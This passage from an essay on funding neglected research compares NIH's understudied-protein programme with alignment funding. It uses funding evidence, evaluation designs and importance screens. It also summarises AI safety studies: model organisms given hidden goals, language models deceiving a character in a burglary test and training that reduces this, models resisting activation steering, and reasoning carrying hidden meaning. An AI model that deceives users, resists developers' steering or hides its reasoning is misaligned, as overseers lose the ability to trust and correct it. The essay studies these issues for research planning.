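The other reason NIH gives for scientists to take up a protein is evidence that it matters, and alignment has an equivalent. Researchers can deliberately train a model to have a hidden goal or to deceive its users, much as biologists breed a mouse with a faulty gene. With these "model organisms", researchers can turn a vague worry into a specific question, such as whether an auditor can find the hidden goal. The models are also easy to share, so every group can try its methods on the same one. But a planted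 goal may be easier to find than one that arose by itself, so researchers still have to show that a method that succeeds on a model organism also works on other models.

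## Whether targeted funding changes what researchers work on

NIH and the alignment funders expect researchers to move toward a neglected problem once somebody has named it, built tools for it and offered to pay. However, researchers may apply only to funding calls that already suit them, or accept a grant and continue much the same work. Several scholars have studied both possibilities in biomedicine, often using NIH records.

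### The price of a small change of direction

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimated how much money it takes to get a scientist to work on something slightly different. The amount depends on the switching cost, which is what a researcher loses in time, skill and output by changing topics. Myers studied NIH calls that set money aside for particular subjects. NIH staff told him that they used these calls to fill "portfolio gaps", areas where the agency had no active grants, so their purpose was similar to the protein list's. Scientists could ignore the calls and enter NIH's much larger open competitions instead.

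Myers first scored how similar each call was to each scientist's earlier papers. He used a formula developed for finding related articles in PubMed:

Sim(a, b) = Σ w(j, a) × w(j, b).

Here a and b are two documents, w(j, a) is the weight of topic j in document a, and the sum runs over all topics. A topic has more weight if the document mentions it often and few other documents mention it. Two documents that discuss the same rare virus therefore score as much more similar than two that both mention a common topic such as cells.

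Myers then looked at who applied, using 20.2 million pairs of one scientist and one call. On average, the chance that the scientist applied was about 5.5 in 10,000. He estimated how this chance rose with similarity and with the money on offer, allowing for the number of rivals each scientist would expect. In one version of the model, one standard deviation more money (a typical-sized difference between calls) raised the chance by about 4.1 in 10,000, while one standard deviation more similarity raised it by 17.5 in 10,000. In comparable versions, similarity had roughly three to six times the effect of money.

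Dividing the first effect by the second gives the rate at which money can make up for distance:

4.1 ÷ 17.5 ≈ 0.23.

So a funder who adds one standard deviation of money can expect to offset only about a quarter of a standard deviation of dissimilarity between a scientist's work and the call. Similarity also matters much more among the scientists closest to a call. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity has roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th. The realistic applicants for a call are therefore a few scientists who already do nearly the work it is meant to fund.

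Myers estimates that a scientist would need a fourfold increase in expected NIH funding to accept a next project one standard deviation further from their earlier work. The abstract of his working paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science*, puts this increase at $1 million a year. The published abstract gives no dollar figure, only the finding that a small change in research direction takes a substantial amount of funding.

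One standard deviation is a small move. Myers gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. He picks three possible next projects, one at the average similarity and one a standard deviation to either side. They are a dengue vaccine trial in monkeys, a DNA vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV, and a new method for tracking genetic changes in viruses. A virologist would recognise all three as closely related work.

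NIH's targeted awards were only about 8% or 9% larger than its open ones, far short of a fourfold increase, and applicants for them were slightly less likely to win (47% against 50%) in the sample Myers used to study productivity. But Myers found that the targeted calls attracted more productive scientists, which may more than offset their extra cost. Myers had been less favourable in the working paper, judging the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research to be about equal. Either way, the benefit comes largely from finding good scientists who work near the topic, and much less from moving those who work far from it.

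Scientists also have reason to fear that changing direction will hurt their reputations. Hill, Yin and colleagues measured how far researchers moved from their existing work in papers and patents, and found that the impact of new work falls steeply with distance, which they call the "pivot penalty". *Scientists face 'pivot penalty' for changing research focus* (Times Higher Education, 2025) reports that the study covered more than 25 million papers over 45 years, and that the penalty applied even to researchers who moved into Covid-19 work. Some of the penalty may arise because scientists whose work is going badly have more reason to leave it. But researchers deciding whether to answer a funding call will see the same pattern and may well be discouraged by it.

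### What researchers do once they have a grant

Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, tested whether the terms of a grant change researchers' behaviour, using a nationally representative survey of professors at major US research universities. They asked each professor to imagine suddenly receiving a grant, and randomly varied its size and length, up to $2 million and 10 years. The professors then chose how the grant would change their work. The options were to take more risks, work faster, expand current projects, make their results more reliable, or pursue projects less related to their current ones.

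Changing a grant's size or length by a realistic 15% to 30% altered the probability that professors would choose a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. On average, professors would give up only about $50,000 for a grant that lasted a year longer. Larger grants tended to make them expand what they were already doing, while smaller ones made them more likely to explore.

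Myers and Tham conclude that a grant's design affects who applies more than it affects what recipients do. Their survey asked professors about a hypothetical grant that they could spend on any research project, so it can't show what happens when a funder names the topic. It is mainly evidence against the idea that a funder can redirect researchers by making ordinary grants bigger or longer. It also mildly supports NIH's choice of $100,000 awards for first attempts.

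Researchers often depart from their own plans too. In *Why researchers change direction*, Coburn draws on her 2025 paper, for which she interviewed 21 biomedical scientists in several countries. They commonly changed direction between winning a grant and publishing the results. Almost all mentioned lucky accidents, and several said that failures had led to them. Institutions prompted some changes, for example by moving malaria researchers onto Covid. Many scientists were able to follow a new lead because their funding left them some protected space. One compared some funders to trains, which reach only the planned destination, and others to jeeps, which can explore.

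Twenty-one interviews can show why researchers change direction but not how often. Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues (2024) examined the frequency in *Unexpectedness in medical research*, using machine learning to sort more than 1.2 million papers from over 90,000 NIH grants into NIH's own subject categories. Seventy percent of the papers had at least one category that their grant did not, or 58% when similar categories were grouped together. Papers from targeted calls were slightly more likely to have an unexpected category, although one might expect such calls to keep researchers closer to the plan.

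Coburn cites this study and two others as showing that research in one area leads to advances in another more than half the time. One of the two, by Yaqub, Coburn and Moore (2024), examined targeted HIV funding. The other, *Cross-disease spillover from research funding*, by Coburn, Yaqub and colleagues, mapped 337,573 papers from grants on four diseases and found that the frequency and direction of these spillovers varied. A paper on HIV can also be about tuberculosis, so a paper in an unexpected category doesn't mean that the researcher abandoned the topic. But a funder that counts every paper from a targeted grant as work on the target will overstate how much attention it has moved, while one that counts only papers on the target will miss some of the research it paid for.

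Funders can also overestimate their influence by assuming that work stops when they reject an application. In *The Effects of Research & Development Funding on Scientific Productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren studied how winning an NIH grant affected a researcher's later publications. They had data on all the training and standard grant proposals that NIH received from 1980 to 2000, and found that the grants had only a small effect. They suggested that this could be because researchers who don't win an NIH grant turn to other funding. If those researchers use it for the same project, the NIH grant would mainly have changed who paid for the work.

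### What happened to the understudied proteins

The programme to illuminate the druggable genome produced many resources for scientists, but a list of resources can't show how many laboratories changed what they study. The programme's own review, *Illuminating the druggable genome* (Sharma, Colvis and colleagues, 2024), lists these resources and describes them as "intended to equip the scientific community" to explore understudied biology. NIH likewise counts the proteins for which the programme made materials or data. These resources do make new research possible. For example, a laboratory with a working antibody for an obscure kinase can do experiments that it couldn't do before.

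Changes in the overall Target Development Level counts are poor evidence of whether the programme changed what researchers work on. The share of human proteins in the dark category fell from 35% in the 2018 count to about 31% in late 2020, but the programme's three protein families can explain very little of that fall. Apart from the smell receptors, they had only 118 dark proteins in 2018, out of 20,120 human proteins. If all 118 had moved up a level, the dark share would have dropped by about 0.6 percentage points. Most of the change must have happened in other proteins, through ordinary growth in the literature or in databases.

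Trends within the families are just as hard to credit to the programme. In *Moving targets in drug discovery*, Zdrazil, Richter and colleagues (2020) followed the major groups of drug targets from 1998 to 2017. Papers on kinases rose steeply from about 2012 and overtook those on G-protein-coupled receptors in 2015, soon after NIH launched its pilot phase. But Zdrazil and colleagues suggest that two large screening studies, published in 2008 and 2011, might have sparked the interest by testing drugs against hundreds of kinases. The rise also includes work on well-known kinases.

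That explanation gives some support for subsidising tools, since the second study pointed to compounds scientists could use to study kinases that lack a dedicated inhibitor. It gives much less support for judging the NIH programme by comparing publication counts before and after 2014.

A fairer test would use NIH's eligibility rules. One condition for the list was a publication score below 50, so an analyst could compare proteins just under that score with similar proteins just over it, before and after the calls. The comparison would be somewhat imprecise because a protein needed to meet only two of three conditions, but it would still separate the effect of the list from a general rise in interest in kinases.

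Other evidence suggests that NIH may have been working on only part of the problem. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues, 2024) examines where neglected genes drop out of research. It covers 909 studies that searched many genes at once for effects on disease or cells. For each study, it compares the genes that gave a significant result, called hits, with the genes that the researchers mentioned in the title or abstract.

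Understudied genes were often hits, meaning that they had significant experimental results. In 148 studies of gene activity, 18,295 genes were hits in at least one experiment, and as a group they were no better known than human genes in general. Only 161 of them were named in titles or abstracts, and these were much better studied than the rest. In 15 studies that switched genes off with the CRISPR editing method, 9,268 genes were hits and 18 were named in a title or abstract. Later papers that cited these studies mostly favoured better-studied genes too, or corrected this bias only slightly.

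An abstract can't list 18,295 genes, so the small number of names is unsurprising, but researchers named famous hits more often than obscure ones. This bias remained when the team counted only one randomly chosen gene from each title and abstract. So the experiments had already produced a first clue about many neglected genes, but researchers dropped those genes when they wrote up the results.

Fear of being ignored would be a poor reason for researchers to drop less-studied genes. Across biomedicine, papers on these genes have tended to get more citations since 2001, though Richardson and colleagues found no significant difference among large-scale studies. This is compatible with the pivot penalty, because Hill and colleagues compared researchers who moved far from their previous work with those who stayed close, while Richardson's team compared obscure genes with popular ones. A neglected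 topic can be good for researchers already working on it and still put those who move into it from distant fields at a disadvantage.

Richardson and colleagues also tested 45 possible explanations for why some hits get more attention, and 33 had a clear association in at least one kind of study. In the gene-activity studies, hits were about four times as likely to appear in a title or abstract if scientists knew of a compound that affected them. The most informative yes-or-no factor was whether a repository had a plasmid (a ring of DNA that laboratories use to work with a gene) for the hit. This fits NIH's theory that tools attract research, but the team cautiously suggests that laboratories instead make plasmids for genes they are already studying.

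A list by itself can also have little effect. An NIH initiative on Alzheimer's disease named a set of promising gene targets, but when members of the same team checked, 44% of the targets had never appeared in the title or abstract of a paper on the disease. Richardson and colleagues therefore built a tool for scientists to use when choosing what to follow up. It shows which hits in a list are understudied, along with features that affect how easily a particular laboratory could work on them.

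Alignment researchers could neglect findings in the same way. An automated audit can find dozens of odd behaviours in a model, but researchers have to choose one or two for the paper. They will be tempted to choose deception, which readers already worry about, over a behaviour that has no name. A funder could ask grantees to publish a full list of the behaviours an audit finds and to investigate at least one unfamiliar one.

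### Whether moving is cheaper in alignment

Some of the barriers that keep biologists from changing topics hardly exist in alignment. Myers notes that single pieces of laboratory equipment routinely cost more than $100,000, whereas an alignment researcher who moves from sparse autoencoders to tests for deception can keep using many of the same models, software libraries and rented chips. The field is also young. If McAleese is right that technical AI safety doubled in size between 2022 and 2025, at least half of its workforce arrived in those three years. Someone two years into a field has less invested in any one agenda than a professor who has run a kinase laboratory for twenty years.

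New investigators may not be especially responsive to targeted funding. In Myers's data, they made up about 20% of applicants to NIH's targeted calls, against 26% in the open competitions, though this comparison doesn't adjust for other differences between the two groups of applicants. New investigators may be reluctant to change topics because they need to publish quickly or depend on a supervisor who wants them to stay on the supervisor's topic.

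How hard it is to switch topics also varies widely within alignment. An interpretability researcher can probably start comparing probes within weeks. To move into agent foundations, the same person would need a different kind of mathematics and a willingness to go a long time without results. Hardly anybody works in that area, so some of the most neglected topics are likely to be hard to switch into.

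AI agents could do more than anything else to help researchers enter unfamiliar empirical topics, because they can write the code and run many of the experiments. They can also suggest what to try next, which could give newcomers much of the advantage that experienced researchers have.

Scientists who use AI agents may still have reasons not to switch fields. If AI helps a scientist think of experiments faster than she can run them, she will have a growing backlog of her own ideas and less reason to take up a funder's. If she does switch, she has to check what the agents produce, which is hard when she doesn't yet know which results in the new field should look suspicious.

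AI also raises the value of staying in a familiar topic. Suppose a researcher produces 10 units of useful work a year and needs six months to learn a new topic. She loses 5 units by switching. If AI halves the learning time but doubles her output in her old topic, she loses three months at 20 units a year, which is still 5. AI reduces this loss only if it helps people learn new topics more than it helps them work in familiar ones. That seems plausible where an agent can do most of the experimental work, and less so where the hard part is choosing the question.

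The effect of a targeted call also depends on what other funding researchers can get. The scientists in Myers's study could always apply to NIH's open competitions, and alignment researchers can turn to growing philanthropic budgets and company salaries. A $10 million call may have drawn many researchers to its topic when the whole field was short of money, but it will probably draw fewer when other funders are offering hundreds of millions for work those researchers already want to do.

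### Newcomers and relabelling

If money has little effect on what researchers study and similarity to their existing work has a large effect, a funder can try to reduce what Myers calls the distance between that work and the new problem, instead of paying researchers to switch. The UK AI Security Institute did this when it sorted its questions by academic discipline, so that newcomers could keep their methods and learn only a new application.

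The Alignment Project's applicants came from hundreds of institutions, so the call reached beyond the few that specialise in alignment. The grant to the economists Bergemann, Morris and colleagues is an example of a good match. But the number of institutions doesn't show how many applicants were new to alignment, or how many would have written much the same paper without the call.

The danger is that applicants will relabel their work, using the words of a funder's call to describe what they would have done anyway. This is easiest under the broad, welcoming calls that suit outsiders. A machine learning group that studies why models fail on unfamiliar data can present the same experiments as research on misaligned goals, and that description may be accurate. NIH had less of this problem because a laboratory that has never worked on a listed protein can't turn its old experiments into work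 on that protein by changing the introduction.

Relabelled work can still be useful, and a funder may be happy to expand a project that its researchers already wanted to do. But the funder should count that as support for existing work, because nobody has changed direction.

Word counts are a poor way to detect relabelling, since an applicant who copies the call's vocabulary will score as highly similar to it. Comparing papers from before the call with papers from after the grant is safer, because nobody can rewrite the earlier ones to fit. Reviewers could also read only the planned experiments, without the title or introduction, and say which problem the experiments would help to solve. If reviewers can't connect the experiments to the problem in the call, the connection may exist only in the introduction.

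Applicants know best what they would do without the grant, so a funder should ask them. It could ask which current project they would drop to make room for the new one, and what they expect to work on for the next year if they aren't funded. The answers should go to whoever evaluates the programme, but not to the people who score applications. Otherwise every applicant will learn to say that the work is impossible without the money.

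### An evaluation that a funder could run

Brookings (2023) published a proposal for an NIH initiative, led by social scientists, that would evaluate the agency's policies to improve them. An alignment funder could start much smaller by keeping proper records of one funding call and tracking both the successful and the unsuccessful applicants.

The most useful comparison is between applicants who narrowly won a grant and those who narrowly missed one. Jacob and Lefgren used this approach, which economists call a regression discontinuity design. Applicants near the cut-off are likely to be similar in ability and interest, so a later difference between them probably comes from the grant. Comparing winners with all rejected applicants would be misleading, because the weakest proposals may have come from people with little commitment to the topic. If reviewers can't separate the applications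 near the cut-off, the funder could choose among them by lottery, which would make the comparison more reliable.

Before anyone sees the results, the funder should write down what counts as work on each topic and record what every applicant has worked on over the previous two years. It should then follow funded and unfunded applicants for three years from the decision. For one-year grants, that leaves two years to see who keeps working on the topic after the money ends. For longer grants, the study should run until at least a year after the last payment. People who don't know which applicants were funded should sort the papers, code and other outputs by topic.

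Papers alone will give an incomplete picture of what researchers work on, especially as AI agents make papers easier to produce. The funder could also use a short yearly questionnaire to ask people what share of their time and computing they spend on the topic, and what other funding they have. If a rejected applicant did the same work with other funding, that is important evidence about whether the grants change what people work on. Some people in both groups will join AI companies and stop publishing. The funder should survey them too, and shouldn't assume they have changed topic.

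Let f be the share of funded applicants still working on the topic a year after their grants end, and r the share of narrowly rejected applicants working on it at the same date. If each grant costs G, the cost of each additional person on the topic is

G ÷ (f − r).

With grants of $200,000, and with 60% of the funded group and 40% of the rejected group on the topic, each additional researcher costs $1 million. A funder who counted every recipient still on the topic as a success would put the figure at about $333,000. Three invented results show how differently the same programme could turn out:

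| Funded applicants on the topic | Rejected applicants on the topic | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | Most people would have done the work anyway |
| 60% | 20% | The grants caused a lasting change for many recipients |
| 20% | 15% | The grants paid for some results, but few people stayed |

A single call may be too small to show whether funding changes what researchers work on. With 20 people in each group and shares of 60% and 40%, the 95% margin of error on the 20-point difference is about 30 points, so the true effect could be zero. With 100 in each group, the margin is about 14 points, which is small enough to rule out zero. The Alignment Project turned down only 41 of its 101 shortlisted applicants, and not all of them will have been borderline. To get a large enough sample, several funders would have to use the same questions and pool their results, or one funder would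 have to repeat its call for several years.

The comparison misses the effect of a call on rejected applicants. They have spent weeks thinking about the topic, and some may keep working on it as a result. This would raise r and make the grants look less useful, even though the call had succeeded. To detect this effect, the funder could follow a sample of similar researchers who never applied. It could also compare each listed topic's share of all alignment work with the shares of similar unlisted topics. This second check would show whether a topic had grown only by taking people from another neglected one.

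The funder should decide in advance what would count as failure. A reasonable rule is that a call has failed to redirect research if, a year after the grants end, funded applicants are less than 10 percentage points more likely than rejected ones to be working on the topic, in a sample large enough to detect a 20-point difference. The call has also failed if each researcher it adds to the topic costs more than hiring one for the same period. A large number of papers, downloads or new tools may justify the spending for other reasons, but it shouldn't change a finding of failure on either test.

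A grantee who stops because she has shown that an approach can't work, like Wentworth's Alice, has done what the funder paid for, and her departure should not count against the programme. The funder can record it as a result if she writes down what she tried and why it failed, so that the next person doesn't have to repeat it.

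## The risk of funding neglected problems that do not matter

A funder can draw researchers to a neglected problem and still waste its money, because the researchers may have been right to avoid it. Researchers want to do useful work, and many know their field better than any grantmaker. If hundreds of them have passed over a problem, that is some evidence that it is unimportant, that nobody can make progress on it, or that it is too badly posed for anyone to say what would count as a solution.

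The objection gets stronger if other funders are competent. Suppose they all have the same aims and good information, and each gives its next dollar to the area where it will do the most good. They will keep adding money to the best areas until returns there fall to the level of the next best. An extra dollar will then do the same good in every funded area, and the only unfunded areas will be those where even the first dollar would do less. A new funder that looked for empty areas would be choosing the worst ones. The usual formula, which divides an area's promise by the number of people working on it, would make those areas look attractive unless the new funder also lowered its estimate of their promise.

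Neglect can be a warning that a problem does not matter, but funders also neglect problems because they disagree about aims or miss things. GiveWell, which researches where donations do the most good, thought it nearly impossible to find a promising area that everyone ignored, though many might be underfunded. *Against neglectedness*, an essay on how people choose causes, argues that even a shallow investigation of a problem provides much stronger evidence about it than neglect does. A funder could reasonably use neglect to decide what to investigate, then screen for importance to decide what to fund.

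### Whether neglected genes deserved their neglect

Biologists can partly check whether their colleagues were right to ignore particular genes. *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* (Eswaran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) compares the 500 human genes with the most papers to a random sample of genes ranked below 10,000th. For each gene, it measures how the human and rhesus macaque versions differ, dividing the rate of changes that alter the protein by the rate of changes that don't. A low ratio means that natural selection has removed most changes to the protein, which usually happens when the body needs the protein to stay as it is.

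The median ratio was 0.077 for the most-studied genes and 0.131 for the little-studied ones. The little-studied genes also tended to have evolved more recently and to be active in fewer tissues, and their typical activity was about a quarter as high. So the genes scientists have ignored show, on average, somewhat weaker signs of importance.

But the two groups differ only in degree. A gene that could change freely would have a ratio of about 1, and both groups are far below that. Eswaran and colleagues point out that some of these traits may also reflect how convenient a gene is to study. An old gene, for example, is more likely to have a counterpart in mice or flies. Activity in few tissues is an especially poor sign that a gene is unimportant, since the body makes insulin almost entirely in the pancreas.

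The sample also left out genes with fewer than ten papers, and the ratio was unavailable for genes without a reliable match in the macaque. The comparison therefore largely omits the most obscure genes, for which the objection could be most accurate.

*Functional unknomics* (Rocha, Jayaram and colleagues, 2023) tested neglected genes in living fruit flies. The team scored proteins by their number of Gene Ontology entries, giving more weight to entries with better evidence. From the lowest scorers, they took genes that humans and flies share and that appear in at least 80% of the available animal genomes. Evolution rarely preserves a useless gene across so many species, so the team had screened for importance before doing any experiments. They then reduced the activity of 260 of these genes, one at a time.

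For 62 genes (24%), all or nearly all of the flies died before adulthood. The team put the other 198 through seven tests, covering male and female fertility, wing growth, the removal of faulty proteins, climbing, and survival under two kinds of stress. Another 59 genes had an effect, bringing the total to 121 of 260 (47%).

When the team rechecked seven of these results by disabling the genes with CRISPR, a more precise method, only four held up. If the same proportion applied to all 59 genes, and all 62 apparently essential genes were in fact essential, about 37% of the 260 would matter in some detectable way. That is still a large share for genes biologists knew almost nothing about.

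Rocha and colleagues conclude that the genes "have not deserved their neglect". This seems right for the genes they chose, but they did not compare them with unknown genes that evolution had not preserved. Their result supports funding neglected genes that pass an importance screen, and is compatible with the finding that neglected genes are on average a little less important.

### The case for trying many neglected ideas

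AE Studio, a software company with an alignment research team, builds its research programme around neglected ideas. It says that the field's talent and funding "concentrate on a handful of consensus agendas" while most plausible ideas go unexplored. It also says that fewer than one in ten alignment researchers expect today's methods to solve alignment before artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) arrives. The company therefore tries many ideas, supplying researchers with engineers and computing power so they can quickly find out which ones work. The *Shallow review*'s entry on this work, *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, lists about 15 full-time equivalents.

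The argument has a simple mathematical form. If each of n ideas has a probability p of being crucial, and they succeed or fail independently, the probability that at least one is crucial is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each of 100 ideas has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 63%. If each has a 0.1% chance, it is only about 10%. Nobody knows which figure is closer, and the objection from neglect is a reason to think that each idea's chance is low. The ideas may also not be independent. If 50 of them assume that methods inspired by the human brain will carry over to AI, they could all fail because that assumption is wrong. Trying 100 ideas also helps only if somebody can recognise the one that works.

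The company's best-known idea is self-other overlap. *Self-Other Overlap*, the post that introduced it, credits a grant programme run by the non-profit Foresight Institute. Some neuroscience studies have found that unusually altruistic people represent themselves and others more similarly. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, tried to produce the same similarity in language models. They gave a model pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they were about the model itself or a character called Bob. Training then reduced the average squared difference between the model's internal activity on the two prompts.

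In the main test, the model is in a house with Bob, a burglar, and both want to steal the same expensive object. Bob asks which of two rooms to look in, and the model deceives him if it names the wrong one. The training reduced deception from 74% to 17% in a model with 7 billion parameters, from 100% to 9% in one with 27 billion, and from 100% to 3% in one with 78 billion. Asking the models to be honest had almost no effect. Training all three models, with five repetitions each, took about 65 minutes on one chip.

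These are large effects, but the training prompts were also about stealing an object and recommending a room, so a model could have learned to name the room with the valuable object without becoming more honest in general. Carauleanu and colleagues therefore tried less similar stories. In a treasure hunt, the two larger models stopped deceiving Bob, while the smallest still did so more than 99% of the time. The explanation is less certain than the result, because the usual measure of overlap did not change in the 27-billion-parameter model, and the team found an increase only when it looked at another part of the network.

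One objection is that an assistant has to keep other people's wishes separate from its own. If someone wants coffee, the AI should bring it to that person, not to itself. The trained models could still say where Bob believed an object was with at least 95% accuracy, so they had not simply confused themselves with him. But this tested whether they could track his beliefs, and the objection is about wants. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) is inspired by the method but calls it "primarily intuition-driven", because the method depends on correctly identifying which internal activity represents the self and which represents others.

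In a later project, *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) pushed a model's internal activity toward an irrelevant topic while it was answering a question. Sometimes the model's answer included a remark that it had gone off topic and then returned to the question, even though the interference continued. Switching off 26 internal features involved in this self-correction reduced it by 25%. Such resistance could protect a model from tampering, but it could also hinder developers who use the same technique to make a model safer.

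AE Studio has produced work that other researchers build on and that a major machine learning conference accepted. To judge whether neglected ideas succeed more often than popular ones, a funder would also need to know how many neglected ideas the company tried and dropped.

The main complaint of people who distrust lists of neglected ideas is that the ideas may not matter. Someone may already have tried an idea and left no record. A commenter on a 2025 essay about obscure safety problems welcomed such lists but suspected that many entries "will have been neglected for good reason".

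Other critics want funders to ask whether a project could do harm if it succeeded. Training an AI on people's brain signals, for example, might teach it what they want, but it might also teach it how to manipulate them. AE Studio looks for methods that make a model both better aligned and more capable, because it expects developers to keep such methods as their models improve. This argument is sensible, but a method that makes AI more capable could also lead to dangerous systems sooner.

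### How funders' own filters bring back the streetlight

Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), the essay that prompted the comment about lists, argues that neglected problems may matter more than average. Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it. They are unlikely to release an AI while they know such a problem is unsolved. Solving it removes a reason to wait, which brings powerful AI closer and leaves less time to solve the illegible problems. Illegible problems also tend to be hard for researchers and funders to understand, so they get neglected. Dai concludes that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

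This depends on leaders holding back when they see an unsolved problem. The same commenter doubted they would, pointing out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after a notorious failure of the company's chatbot. Legible problems might also be legible because they are important, in which case Dai's advice would send scarce researchers to do fruitless work. Dai discusses another counterargument, from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that researchers may have to solve some obvious problems before they can make progress on obscure ones.

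Dai's *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* includes the difficulty of winning a race to build AI while taking safety precautions, and the question of whether AI will be good at philosophy. It is hard to think of an experiment that would settle how much either problem matters.

Even funders who reject most of Dai's argument should take seriously the point that reviewers can more easily see the importance of a problem they already understand. Screening neglected problems for importance will therefore tend to reject unfamiliar problems along with unimportant ones, and could leave a funder with a list of familiar ones. Open Philanthropy's high bar for conceptual work and entirely new approaches may have had this effect.

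### Why importance is harder to check in alignment

A biologist can reduce the activity of a gene in a fly and see whether the fly dies. Geneticists can study what happens to people who inherit a faulty copy of a gene. This evidence has biases, since scientists find more disease links for the genes they study most, but it is about organisms that already exist.

An alignment problem may matter only in systems that nobody has built yet. For example, a model's written reasoning might carry a hidden meaning. This matters a great deal if future AI systems do their important thinking in writing, and much less if they do it in a form that people can't read. Two experts could therefore agree about every experiment on today's models and still give this problem very different scores.

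A problem's importance can also depend on whether someone solves a different one. In the discussion of Dai's essay, the commenter suggested that most philosophical questions could wait until after people build a very powerful AI, provided that the AI lets people correct it. If so, progress on corrigibility would make the philosophical questions less urgent, though somebody would still have to decide which corrections to make.

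When experts disagree about the future, a funder can score each problem under several forecasts. Suppose problem X has a promise of 10 if future AI resembles today's and 0 otherwise, while problem Y has a promise of 10 only if future AI is very different. If the funder gives the first forecast a probability of 70%, the expected scores are 7 for X and 3 for Y. If returns are logarithmic, as in the usual formula, and both problems start with equally few researchers, the best division is 70% of the researchers for X and 30% for Y, so the programme doesn't depend entirely on the most popular forecast.

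### Four ways to screen for importance

Expert ratings are the cheapest way to screen problems, but the people who know a neglected area best are usually those who chose to work on it. Other raters may know little more than its name. A funder could ask raters to state their forecasts separately from their scores, to tell whether they gave a low score because the problem seems unlikely to arise or because the proposed research seems unlikely to help.

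A **written argument from problem to harm** takes more work but is easier to check. The applicant could estimate four probabilities:

1. Future AI systems will have the problem.
2. Companies won't fix it in the ordinary course of business.
3. It will then cause serious harm.
4. The research would produce a solution in time, and developers would use it.

If each of the four steps has a probability of 50%, given the ones before it, the whole argument has a probability of about 6%. That can justify a grant if the harm is very large, and a reviewer can now see which step to dispute.

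The applicant should also explain why other people have avoided the problem. Perhaps it needs mathematics that few alignment researchers know, or nobody had a suitable model to experiment on until this year. Neither reason suggests that the problem is unimportant. If several good researchers have tried it and made no progress, the applicant should say what would be different this time.

Relying on written arguments favours applicants who write well and problems that are easy to explain. A funder could cheaply offset this, and follow Dai's advice, by paying someone to spend a month making the best case for an obscure problem before reviewers judge it.

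Small pilot grants are better at showing whether anyone can make progress than whether the progress would matter. They need a stopping rule that states in advance what result would end the funding. Even a reasonable rule can end the wrong project. In the self-other overlap experiments, a funder who required the method to work on the treasure hunt in the smallest model would have ended a project that succeeded in both larger ones. Applicants should be allowed to name the conditions in which their idea has its best chance, and the funder should stop if it fails even under those conditions.

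AI is making some pilot studies very cheap. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had five AI agents look for ways to train a model out of one fault at a time, such as deception or flattery. The agents tried roughly 150 methods for each fault. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, so running five for the maximum of 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the computing needed for training. The team paid human researchers $150 an hour for up to eight hours, or up to $1,200 each.

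The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which the team had both. The humans had no chance to revise their ideas, and the best of 150 noisy scores is probably partly luck, but the methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen. At these prices, a funder can afford a search in which 149 of 150 attempts are useless.

However, the agents needed existing benchmarks to measure their progress, and many neglected problems have none. They needed several, because methods tuned on a single benchmark did not carry over to other tests. The study also gives only mixed support for trying as many different things as possible. Scores kept rising while the variety of the agents' ideas stayed about the same. Starting the five agents from different human ideas did not help, though requiring them to be more original sometimes did. Variety may matter more when there is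 no score to guide the search.

A funder has much less reason to doubt a problem that researchers can already produce in current models. But a problem that today's models don't have could still appear in far more capable ones. Where possible, researchers should test models of several sizes, because a mild problem that gets worse as models grow may deserve money sooner than a serious one that is shrinking.

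### What a second screen gains and loses

If 10 of 100 neglected areas matter, and reviewers approve 70% of those and 20% of the rest, they will fund 7 areas that matter and 18 that do not. That means 28% of the funded areas matter. A second, independent screen of the same quality would pass 70% of the 7 and 20% of the 18.

| | Areas funded | Funded areas that matter | Share that matter | Good areas rejected |
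|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screen | 100 | 10 | 10% | 0 |
| One screen | 25 | 7 | 28% | 3 |
| Two independent screens | 8.5 | 4.9 | 58% | 5.1 |

The second screen doubles the share of funded areas that matter, but the funder now rejects more than half of the good ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the cost of a grant. Suppose a full grant costs $1 million and the second screen is a $100,000 pilot. Without pilots, the funder spends $25 million on 25 areas. With them, it spends $2.5 million on pilots and $8.5 million on full grants, a total of $11 million. It saves $14 million but loses 2.1 good areas, a saving of about $6.7 million for each good area lost. If funding a good area is worth more than that, the funder should skip the pilots and fund all 25.

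The first screen is much easier to justify, because without it the funder would spend another $75 million to reach three more good areas, or $25 million for each one.

This assumes that the two screens make independent mistakes. In the fruit fly study, 162 of the first 358 genes tested seemed essential. Other scientists then discovered that some of the fly lines carried inserted DNA at a site that could harm the fly by itself. Rocha and colleagues removed 98 lines, nearly all of which had looked lethal. The CRISPR check was useful because it used a different method, whereas repeating the experiment with the same flies would have reproduced the mistake.

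Two panels of alignment researchers with the same forecasts could have the same trouble. In the extreme case, the second panel approves exactly what the first did, and the share of approved problems that matter stays at 28%. A pilot, or a panel of people who expect a different kind of AI, would add more information than a second panel with the same forecasts.

If reviewers share a preference for familiar problems, it does more damage with each round. Suppose five of the ten good areas are easy to explain and reviewers pass 90% of them, while the other five are hard to explain and reviewers pass only half. The average pass rate is still 70%, but after two rounds about 4.1 of the easy areas survive and only 1.3 of the hard ones. The easy areas' share of the good ones rises from half to about three-quarters.

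A funder could instead accept an area if *either* of two independent panels approves it. Then 9.1 of the 10 good areas would pass, along with 32.4 of the 90 others, and 22% of the funded areas would matter. That is a poor way to choose million-dollar grants but a reasonable way to choose pilots, especially if the panels disagree about what future AI will be like.

### When a low hit rate is worth paying for

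If p is the share of funded areas that matter, V the value of funding one that does and C the cost of a grant, funding is worthwhile on average when

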